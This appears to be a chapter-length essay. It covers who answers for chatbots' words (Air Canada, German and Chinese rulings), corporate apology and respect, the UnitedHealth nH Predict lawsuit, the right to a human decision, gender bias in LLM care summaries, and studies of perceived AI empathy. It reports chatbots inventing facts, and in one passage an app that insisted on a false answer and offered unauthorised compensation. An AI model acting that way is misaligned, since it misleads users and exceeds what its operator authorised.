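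Rivers called the argument remarkable and rejected it. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The link did not help the airline, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone you owe a duty of care, who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

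The airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been a simple system that chose among prepared answers. A company can hardly disown an answer that its own staff wrote, but it is harder to decide who is responsible for a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or read.

### Later rulings on who answers for a machine's words

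The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, faced that problem in May 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. A visitor to a cosmetic clinic's website had asked its chatbot whether the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot falsely said they were and offered an appointment.

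The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on the answer, and that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material. The judges held that the answers were still the clinic's own conduct, mainly because the clinic had control over the chatbot. After the association complained, the clinic had it altered to stop the false answers, which turned out to be easy. The judges accepted that nobody had decided on the particular answer, but the clinic had decided to use the chatbot. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of the law firm Unverzagt concludes from the ruling that a business that puts a chatbot on its website bears the risk of invented answers, at least under German unfair competition law. The judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

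Two weeks later, a Munich court ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. One summary had described a publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to firms with which, on the evidence, it had no connection. LG München I (2026) held that the summary was Google's own statement, partly because it made claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited. But the judges gave the statement less free-speech protection because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. They called it "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as translated in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Schneier and Sanders welcome the ruling. Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to Security Management.

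Legislators and regulators have taken the same approach. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault, as DLA Piper notes in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says in its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is.

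A Chinese court reached a different result on different facts. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes the case. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025 the court dismissed his claim, holding that the app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. Sixth Tone reports that the court also found that the developer had not authorised the app to express intentions on its behalf.

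The results differ partly because the facts did. Moffatt used an airline's chatbot, in the place where the airline sells tickets, to ask about the airline's own fares. Liang asked a general chatbot about a university unconnected to its developer, which had never set the chatbot up to offer compensation. But the courts also disagree about whether people may trust what a chatbot tells them. The Hangzhou court thought a user could not reasonably rely on a chatbot's offer of compensation because these systems' answers are so uncertain. The judges in Hamm answered a similar argument by saying that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot if it had expected its customers to distrust it.

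### How a company can apologise

Courts can make a company pay for a chatbot's words without assuming the company thinks or feels anything. An apology seems to require more, because somebody has to form a judgment about what happened. It isn't obvious that a company, rather than the people who work there, can do that.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be an agent. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals. An airline keeps records, aims to make money, and changes its prices when the records show empty seats. A sceptic will reply that this is shorthand for what its managers believe and want. List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting, usually told about a panel of judges. Suppose instead that three managers have to decide whether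 to give Moffatt a refund. They all agree that the airline owes it only if the chatbot misled Moffatt and the airline is responsible for its chatbot.

| | Did the chatbot mislead Moffatt? | Does the airline answer for it? | Does it owe a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each manager's are consistent. If the panel reported the majority's answer to each question, it would tell Moffatt that the chatbot was misleading, that the airline is responsible for it, and that the airline owes nothing. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers. To be consistent, the panel might vote only on the first two questions and let those answers decide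 the refund. It would then support a refund that two of its three members personally oppose. That view belongs to the panel, and its procedure is a better guide to its next decision than its members' opinions.

List and Pettit set a higher standard for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge which is which from the evidence available to it, and control what it does. An airline deciding on a refund meets all three requirements.

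A company also needs a way of speaking. When a clerk tells a customer "we gave you the wrong information, and we're sorry", the "we" is the company. She can apologise for the company because it has given her a role that includes doing so, and customers understand that role. The company has apologised even if she privately thinks the customer is a nuisance. Likewise, a government has apologised when its ambassador delivers the apology, even if the ambassador disagrees with every word of it.

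This is easier to accept on an expressive theory of action. In "Expressive Theories of Law" (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue that actions express attitudes, and that what an action expresses depends more on how people could reasonably understand it in context than on what the person acting intended. Laws that segregated schools by race expressed contempt for Black children, whatever a particular legislator felt. The legal scholar Matthew Adler objected that the meaning of a law has no moral importance of its own. His objection is weaker for apologies, since their main purpose is to convey a meaning.

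This account doesn't require the speaker to have feelings, so a chatbot's lack of them doesn't prevent it from delivering a company's apology. But a chatbot falls somewhere between a clerk and a letter. Someone at the company approved the letter and knew what it said. The clerk chooses her own words, but she belongs to the company and can tell her manager what she promised. When a language model writes an apology, the customer may be the only person who reads it.

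### When the chatbot's words are the company's acknowledgement

Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement to Moffatt and never apologised for it. But suppose Moffatt had gone back to it in December and it had replied that Air Canada was sorry for giving the wrong information. That reply would be the airline's acknowledgement only if the airline had authorised it, was bound by it, learned of the complaint, and could be made to put things right.

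Authority comes first because without it the words aren't the company's. A hacker who posts an apology on Air Canada's website has not apologised for Air Canada. The airline had put its chatbot there to answer questions about fares, so it had authorised the chatbot to speak on that subject, though not to give this particular answer. Companies rarely approve their employees' sentences one by one either, and a shop assistant who misquotes a price is still speaking for the shop. But admitting fault is different from quoting fares. If Air Canada had never authorised the chatbot to handle complaints, the chatbot's apology might have had no more authority than the app's offer of 100,000 yuan to Liang.

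A company must also be bound by its chatbot's words, or it can apologise one day and deny everything the next. Air Canada tried to avoid being bound, and lost. But Rivers made the airline pay for a careless false statement, not for breaking a promise. If it had taken reasonable care over the chatbot, Moffatt might have lost this claim despite relying on the same words. That reasoning doesn't fit DLA Piper's suggestion that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault.

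Under British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, a court may not treat an apology as an admission of fault. The Act is meant to let people say sorry without fear of losing a lawsuit, which is humane, but it also lets a company apologise through a chatbot and contest the claim the next day. A customer would do better with a specific commitment, such as "we will refund $650.88 by Friday".

The company must learn of the complaint because an acknowledgement responds to one person's claim, so someone or something with the power to act for the company has to take in that claim. If Moffatt's complaint had stayed in a chat log that nobody opened, the sentence "Air Canada is sorry" would not have expressed any view that Air Canada held about Moffatt. The airline did learn of the complaint, through human staff, and by 8 February 2023 it had conceded that the chatbot was misleading.

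Google's handling of the Munich complaint was worse. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. LG München I found that even after these notices Google had not compared the summary with the pages it cited. A company can't acknowledge complaints if it makes them hard to deliver.

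The last requirement comes from Darwall's idea of standing, since a person with a claim can demand a remedy rather than just hope for one. Moffatt could use an inexpensive tribunal without a lawyer, and about fifteen months after the conversation won an order enforceable through the provincial court. So a customer could make Air Canada put things right, but only by persisting for more than a year over a few hundred dollars.

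Before that, Air Canada had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as goodwill. Like the man who moves his foot only out of sympathy, the airline treated its offer as help rather than as something it owed. A smaller sum offered as part of a debt would have acknowledged Moffatt's claim better. The airline admitted its error but not his claim, although by then it had everything it needed to admit both.

The clinic in Hamm behaved similarly. It switched the chatbot off at once, called the answers a regrettable technical oversight, and had a filter installed to stop the chatbot using the word for "specialist". But it refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the claims, or to pay the association's costs of €260. Under German law, changing the chatbot did not remove the presumed risk of repetition, so the court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000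 for each breach. This seems a sensible way to treat corporate regret in general, since a company can reverse a technical fix as easily as it made it.

### Is a liable company a respectful one?

Someone might accept all this and still object that a company can be liable to its customers without respecting them. Courts make owners pay when their dogs bite, but this doesn't show that either the owner or the dog respects the victim. A company could even choose to keep paying damages because compensating one customer in fifty is cheaper than fixing the chatbot.

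The objection is right about liability taken alone. The four conditions settle whether a machine's words can be the company's acknowledgement, but a company that meets them can still use those words to brush people off. Whether it respects its customers depends on how it treats them when nobody is forcing it, which is Pettit's test of whether good treatment would continue if it stopped being convenient. In June 2026 The Drive reported that a Canadian BMW dealership's chatbot had offered a man named Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his car, mistaking the amount he owed for the amount the dealership would pay. The dealership reinstated the offer to "do right" by him, but only after CBC News had contacted it. Reinstating the offer is therefore weak evidence of respect, though it would have been fairly good evidence before CBC got in touch. Giacomelli also said he felt embarrassed to have been negotiating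 with a bot, which the money did not remedy.

Liability still matters to respect. A company that can disown its chatbot does not need to listen to the people it misleads. A company also expresses an attitude through its arguments in court. Air Canada's position, taken literally, was that customers could not hold it liable for anything its representatives said. On Anderson and Pildes's account, that argument was dismissive even if all the airline's staff were sorry about Moffatt's grandmother.

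Defenders of the attitude view have the more basic objection that if a chatbot can't respect Moffatt because nothing in it cares about Moffatt, then a company can't either. A company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, so attributing the respect to the company instead of the model wouldn't supply the missing inner life.

List and Pettit could reply that a company's attitudes are the ways it weighs things when it decides, so a company that regularly gives customers' claims their proper weight has the attitude that recognition respect requires. Anyone who thinks respect needs feeling will object that this assumes the point in dispute. A better reply is that a company contains people. The employee who read Moffatt's screenshot could see that a bereaved person had trusted the airline and lost money as a result, and could have argued for a refund for that reason. Her understanding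 was available to the company in a way that no chatbot's is, and a well-run complaints department lets such understanding affect the outcome.

But this reply works only while somebody is reading. An airline could hand over its complaints, refunds and policy changes to AI agents and have people look only at monthly totals. It could still meet the four conditions, since it would have authorised the agents, would be bound by them, would have the complaint in a system that acts on it, and could be sued. Yet by the reply's own standard, little in the airline would care about Moffatt. Those who hold the institutional view must therefore either accept that conduct is enough, which brings them close to the conduct view, or insist on a person somewhere in the process. That demand is related to the claim that people have a right to a human decision.

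If companies can respect people without having feelings, perhaps AI systems can too. List and Pettit can hardly rule this out, because their first example of an agent is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. List's 2021 article "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" treats companies and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that raise many of the same questions about responsibility.

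The robot is an agent, but nobody would hold it responsible, because it can't judge right from wrong. Air Canada's 2022 chatbot would not count as responsible either, because it had no control over refunds and there is no sign that it could have weighed Moffatt's claim against the airline's policy. A current model with access to the booking system and a refund budget is a much harder case. It faces a real choice, it can often explain correctly which option is fair, and its decision takes effect. List and Pettit's requirements give no clear reason to deny that it is responsible, unless its judgements turn out to change with the customer's tone or the wording of its instructions.

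For now, the company differs from the model mainly in its legal and practical standing among people. It has money, an address and directors, it stays the same party from year to year, and Moffatt could take it to a tribunal. People could extend some of these arrangements to machines. Van der Rijt and colleagues would still object that the machine cannot return the respect it receives, but they would then have to explain how an airline can.

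## An insurer's algorithm and the decision to stop paying for care

If a company can respect its customers only through a person in the process, whether it respects them depends largely on what that person does. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, says that only doctors decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but some of its customers and their families say it used a program called nH Predict to make those decisions instead.

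Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, describes Lokken's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023.

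### What the two sides say about nH Predict

The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar patients. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), by Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a physician's decision, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and that employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs. Potter adds that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the projected number of days, according to its internal documents.

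The 90 per cent error rate in many headlines is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients who appeal against a refusal win more than 90 per cent of the time. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 wins, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 patients would have won. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figure is still a good reason for patients to appeal.

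UnitedHealth Group gave its fullest answer in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026). The memorandum describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange services such as home care before a patient leaves a nursing facility. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. According to the company, only these directors refuse care, and they do so after looking at the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

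This position is narrower than the one Tunheim recorded a year earlier, when UnitedHealth denied any use of the tool. The company now accepts that coordinators use the projections to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, though it says they make the final choice of date using their clinical judgement. So even by the company's account, the program influences when a patient's cover is reviewed.

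No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. UnitedHealth had told customers in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the court can decide whether the company did what it said without deciding what Medicare should cover. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth issues a new refusal whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that get near the final stage so that they never reach a court. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that these allegations were true, and has not ruled on whether they are.

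In a March 2026 *Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated its coordinators. She did not require the source code, and she left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later. She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, *Refusal of Recovery*, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests that the tool contributed to the increase, but naviHealth's reviewers arrived at the same time as its software, so we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

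The case is still at an early stage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the company's lawyers call the central allegation false and note that nobody has yet testified in a deposition. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say that customers overpaid for their plans, and the company wants to reply that a regulator approved its rates. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other customers. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Some plaintiffs have died. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate, and estates have also replaced two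 others whom Tunheim's opinion listed in their own names.

The two remaining claims depend on whether a human being made the coverage decisions, as the company had promised, not on whether the refusals were medically correct. A court might well regard a physician's signature as enough, but that wouldn't settle whether the signature is enough to show respect for Lokken.

### Bearing the moral weight

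Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that the decision to stop paying could have wronged Lokken even if he no longer needed daily skilled care after 19 days. She thinks recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of a decision that will change a person's life. Her own examples include a life sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment.

A person bears the moral weight of a decision only if they endorse it as their own judgement about this particular patient, knowing what it will mean for the patient's life. Passing on a computer's conclusion is not enough. Susienka also thinks the person should feel something. A doctor who cuts off an old man's care without any discomfort has missed part of what she is doing, even if she is right to do it.

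This differs from having someone to blame. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when an automated system makes a mistake and nobody can fairly be held accountable. An insurer could close that gap by agreeing in advance to pay for every mistake. Lokken's family would then know whom to sue, even if nobody at the company had ever thought about him. Susienka's concern is that nobody thought about the person, which can happen even when the decision is correct and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

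She argues that an AI system cannot fill it because such a system has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A physician, by contrast, can break her own leg and may end up in a nursing facility herself. Functionalists would dispute some of this, but Susienka has another reason that doesn't depend on what machines are like inside. Doctors, judges and fellow citizens already have duties to the people they decide about, and a machine would not stand in those relationships even if it could bear the responsibility.

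She also fears that people who hand over their decisions will lose the habit of judging, and with it their sense of responsibility for the society they live in. She draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A physician who has to refuse care to one patient after another may come to think that the coverage rules are too harsh and say so, but a program applies the same rules without objecting.

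Susienka doubts that it is enough to have a person sign off on the system's recommendations. Supervisors are often reluctant to overrule such systems, and employers who bought a system to save time have little reason to encourage them to. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones". Like the front of a car in a crash, they absorb the damage when something goes wrong, although they control only part of what happens. Their signature then provides someone to blame, which Susienka already considered insufficient.

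If true, the plaintiffs' allegations would closely fit this description. An employee who must keep within 1 per cent of a projection has hardly any room to judge, whatever professional licence she holds. If the company's account is correct, its medical directors could be doing much of what Susienka asks. She would still want to know how long they spend on each case and whether directors who approve a lot of care face consequences.

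### Would a human decision be better?

Susienka compares an AI system with a conscientious human being, but many patients would not have their claims reviewed by such a person. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If the allegation is true, the doctors did not bear the moral weight of these decisions, and it is hard to see what patients gained from having a human doctor approve each refusal.

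Susienka can accept this, because she holds that being human is necessary for bearing the weight, not that it is sufficient. But the example shows that attention matters a great deal. If a hurried doctor and a program both fail to attend to the patient, they fail in the same way, and a health system that can offer only hurried doctors can't claim to protect dignity by keeping them.

Susienka also relies on Darwall's idea of recognition respect, but Darwall defines it by the weight a person's status gets in a decision and doesn't mention feelings. A physician may read the whole file, call the nursing facility, change her mind because of what she hears, and go home without feeling any burden. She seems to have given Lokken everything Darwall's definition requires. Discomfort might be evidence that a physician took him seriously, but it isn't what taking him seriously means.

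Equality is a harder problem for Susienka. Everyone has the same claim to recognition respect, yet human decision-makers vary enormously. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 per cent. Both judges may have felt the weight of every case, but an applicant's result still depended heavily on which judge they happened to get, which is a poor way to treat people of equal standing. An accurate system that applied one standard to all applicants would remove this form of disrespect.

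Susienka considers a version of this objection and replies that treating everyone the same is not the same as recognising them. A court with only AI judges would treat all defendants alike, and no one would have recognised any of them. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether a lack of recognition is worse than inconsistent judgment. Someone who faces deportation because of which judge she was assigned could reasonably prefer consistency to recognition.

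A patient may also simply want the right answer. Suppose Lokken could have chosen between a kind physician who wrongly stopped his care after 19 days and a program that correctly extended it. Most people in his position would choose the program, and that wouldn't show a lack of self-respect. Susienka's position is consistent with this. She claims that something of moral value is lost when nobody bears the weight, but she allows that we may sometimes accept the loss to gain something more important. She also allows that people who have suffered from biased officials might prefer an AI decision, and says she doesn't mean to stop them. She would let public debate decide where the loss is too great.

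Her argument is weaker when she objects that a statistical system judges people by others who resemble them, and that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. This goes too far. A doctor who says that most people of Lokken's age with his fracture need three months to recover is also reasoning from similar patients, and it would be odd to call this disrespectful. It would become disrespectful if she kept to the estimate after he had shown her why he was different. Similarly, using nH Predict's projection of 19 days doesn't seem to wrong Lokken, as long as someone is willing to abandon it when his therapist reports that he still can't stand.

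### How people judge human and automated decisions

Researchers can measure whether people feel respected by a decision more easily than whether the decision respects them. They usually ask people to read about a decision, telling some that a human made it and others that a machine did.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli, Stamhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports two such experiments on courts, with 1,822 participants. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be quicker and cheaper but trusted human judges more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated, which is roughly what Susienka would predict.

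*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), suggests a different explanation. Their participants also thought human judges were fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and a decision they could understand. People seemed to favour human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine could understand a person's point of view. If that is right, part of the preference for human judges might disappear as people come to believe that machines are accurate, and Susienka could not cite that part as support for her view.

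*Medical AI and Human Dignity*, by Formosa, Rogers, Griep and colleagues (2022), reports the experiment closest to Lokken's case. It varied whether a human or an AI made a medical decision, whether the outcome was good or bad for the patient, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or an allocation of scarce resources. Participants then rated how respectful and dignified the treatment was. They generally preferred human decision-makers and found the AI dehumanising. Who decided affected the ratings more than the outcome did in the diagnosis cases, but less in the allocation cases. An insurer's decision to stop paying is closer to allocation, so patients like Lokken might object more to the refusal itself than to the use of an algorithm. The same group found something similar in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), where people on some measures preferred a favourable decision by an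 AI to an unfavourable one by a human.

Older studies help to explain why people find automated decisions disrespectful. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. People thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them, because they assumed it had reduced them to numbers and left out their circumstances. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found a similar worry among business students who were offered a free stress assessment. Although the students were told that a doctor and a computer were equally accurate, 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would do the assessment, compared with about 27 per cent when a computer would. Further experiments suggested that people expect a machine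 to overlook what is unique about them.

All these studies took place before most people had used a capable chatbot. A patient who has talked through a diagnosis with one may no longer expect a machine to ignore his circumstances. The studies also compare a machine with humans in general, and leave out the comparison that matters most for Susienka, between a doctor who has studied the file and one who has signed without opening it. If patients who knew the difference felt as disrespected by the careless doctor as by the program, that would suggest they want somebody's attention, and care whether it is human mainly because they assume only humans can give it.

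### The right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she cites Aziz Huq and the philosopher John Tasioulas as advocates of such a right. She is right about Tasioulas, who argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that we have reason to care about how a decision is made as well as whether it is correct. A prisoner can reasonably want to be sentenced by a fellow citizen who is subject to the same law and can take responsibility for the sentence.

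The legal scholar Huq reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, despite the title of his paper, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right: human decisions might be more accurate, they might give people a better chance to take part and hear reasons, they might be better reasoned and more individual, and machine decisions might harm third parties. He finds that none of these justifies a general right. He argues that people would usually do better with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A machine is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that of the patients it gives a 70 per cent chance of going home within a month, about 70 per cent do.

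Susienka could answer that none of Huq's four grounds quite captures her reason for wanting the right, which is that a person should bear the weight of the decision. But her reason is the hardest to write into law. A court can check whether a doctor opened a file and for how long, but it can't easily check whether the doctor took the patient's situation to heart.

European law has the best-known version of the right. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask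 for human intervention, put their point of view, and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter. An insurer using such data would normally need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" limits this a good deal, since an organisation can try to escape the article by having someone sign off on the decision. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that say human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. If a European insurer's doctors drew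 strongly on a projected discharge date, the projection might also count as the decision, even if a physician signed the letter.

But Article 22 does not give people what Susienka wants. Where an exception applies, a machine may decide first, and a human being looks at the decision only if the person affected objects. If only one patient in 500 appeals, as the American plaintiffs allege, the other 499 would get no human review. The article also does not require the reviewer to explain the decision to the patient in person or to have any particular relationship with them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the conditions under which organisations may automate such decisions, which would make it look even less like a right to be judged by a person.

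American Medicare rules come closer in one respect. According to Judge Tunheim's opinion, an insurer must consider the patient's medical history, their physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when it decides whether care is necessary. This duty to look at the individual applies to the first decision as well as to appeals. UnitedHealth says that its staff can approve care quickly but only a physician can refuse it. That division of labour also has some merit. Few patients would feel demeaned if a machine approved their care, so it makes sense to save doctors' attention for refusals.

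### Misrecognition by a system that recognises nobody

People who discover that a system has classified them wrongly because of their sex or race often describe the experience as an insult, not as a malfunction. But on Susienka's account, an AI system cannot recognise anyone, so it might seem unable to misrecognise anyone either, just as a stone can't snub you because it was never able to greet you.

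In *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, Rosalie Waelen and Michał Wieczorek (2022) argue that gender bias in AI is wrong partly because it leads to discrimination and partly because it resembles the forms of misrecognition that Honneth describes. Biased systems fail to recognise women's needs, rights and accomplishments, which correspond to what Honneth calls love, legal respect and esteem. They can therefore harm a woman's view of herself, as misrecognition by people can. Waelen and Wieczorek conclude that technical repairs are not enough, because the bias comes from how people grant and deny recognition to each other.

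Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025). He took the case notes of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each set with only the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma, a model from 2024, emphasised physical and mental health problems more in its summaries of the men's notes and played down the women's needs more often. From the same notes, it might describe an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and an 84-year-old woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no difference on any of Rickman's measures.

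He measured summaries, not the care people later received, so the effect on care is an inference, though a natural one. A social worker with forty cases may read only the summary. She would then believe that a woman is coping, and might arrange less help for her than for a man with identical notes. The woman may never find out why. The summary would give the social worker a false impression of her, and the local authority would act on it, even though Gemma itself has no opinion of her.

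This seems to resolve most of the puzzle. A system that can't recognise people can still distort the recognition they get from others, much as a forged reference can ruin someone's reputation. The local authority, not the system, misrecognises the woman by treating her as someone who needs less than she does. This also makes it worse than an ordinary mistake. If Gemma had confused two patients' medication, the error would have been dangerous but wouldn't have reflected a view of either patient. A tendency to take women's difficulties less seriously repeats a way of treating women that is much older than the software, and they have good reason to take it as the same insult.

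Llama 3's result is only a partial answer to Waelen and Wieczorek, because choosing a better model solves only the part of the problem that Rickman measured. He compared two versions of the same notes, so his test detects only the bias that a model adds. If the social workers who wrote the notes had already played down the women's needs, a perfectly neutral model would pass that on and still score well. To find that bias, somebody would have to compare the notes with the people they describe.

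None of the court documents suggests that nH Predict treats men and women differently, and a wrong projection for Lokken could have been an ordinary mistake. The allegation about appeals is more serious because, if it is true, UnitedHealth promptly sent patients another refusal after they had persuaded an independent reviewer that they still needed care. However accurate the program was on average, the company would have misrecognised these patients by continuing to act on a picture of their needs that they had already shown to be false.

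## A comforting message, with and without an AI label

Suppose a woman whose father has just died writes about it online and receives this message: "You were on your way to tell him how much he meant to you. I'm so sorry you never got the chance." It comforts her. Then she learns that a language model wrote it. She may feel that she has lost something, even though the words are as kind as before and, unlike the customers of the airline and the insurer, she hasn't lost any money or care.

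Psychologists can measure this loss, because they can keep a message the same and change only what the reader believes about who wrote it.

### The same words under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person wrote a reply, which the researchers labeled, sometimes falsely, as coming from an AI or a human. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply.

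A follow-up study suggests why the AI's words did well. Independent raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while the humans made more practical suggestions. Someone who hears about your quarrel with your sister and immediately suggests a family holiday may be giving good advice, but he hasn't shown that he listened. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that people in Yin's experiment felt about equally heard by an AI and by a human when they knew which was which, so the AI's better words and its unwelcome label roughly cancelled out.

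*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label, human or AI, changed. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) describes the procedure of the first study, which had 725 participants. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote a reply, and then rated it.

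People found the reply more empathic when they thought a human had written it. The average ratings for the two labels differed by 0.34 standard deviations, which is fairly small. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who believed in a human partner would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.43 standard deviations, on a scale that measured warmth, uplift, and trust and respect between the partners. That scale is the closest measure of whether people felt respected.

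Psychologists divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. In a later study, the researchers had the AI write replies that each emphasised one of these. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding. Replies that emphasised sharing or caring seemed more empathic when people believed a human had written them. So people seem willing to accept that a machine understands their grief but not that it shares it.

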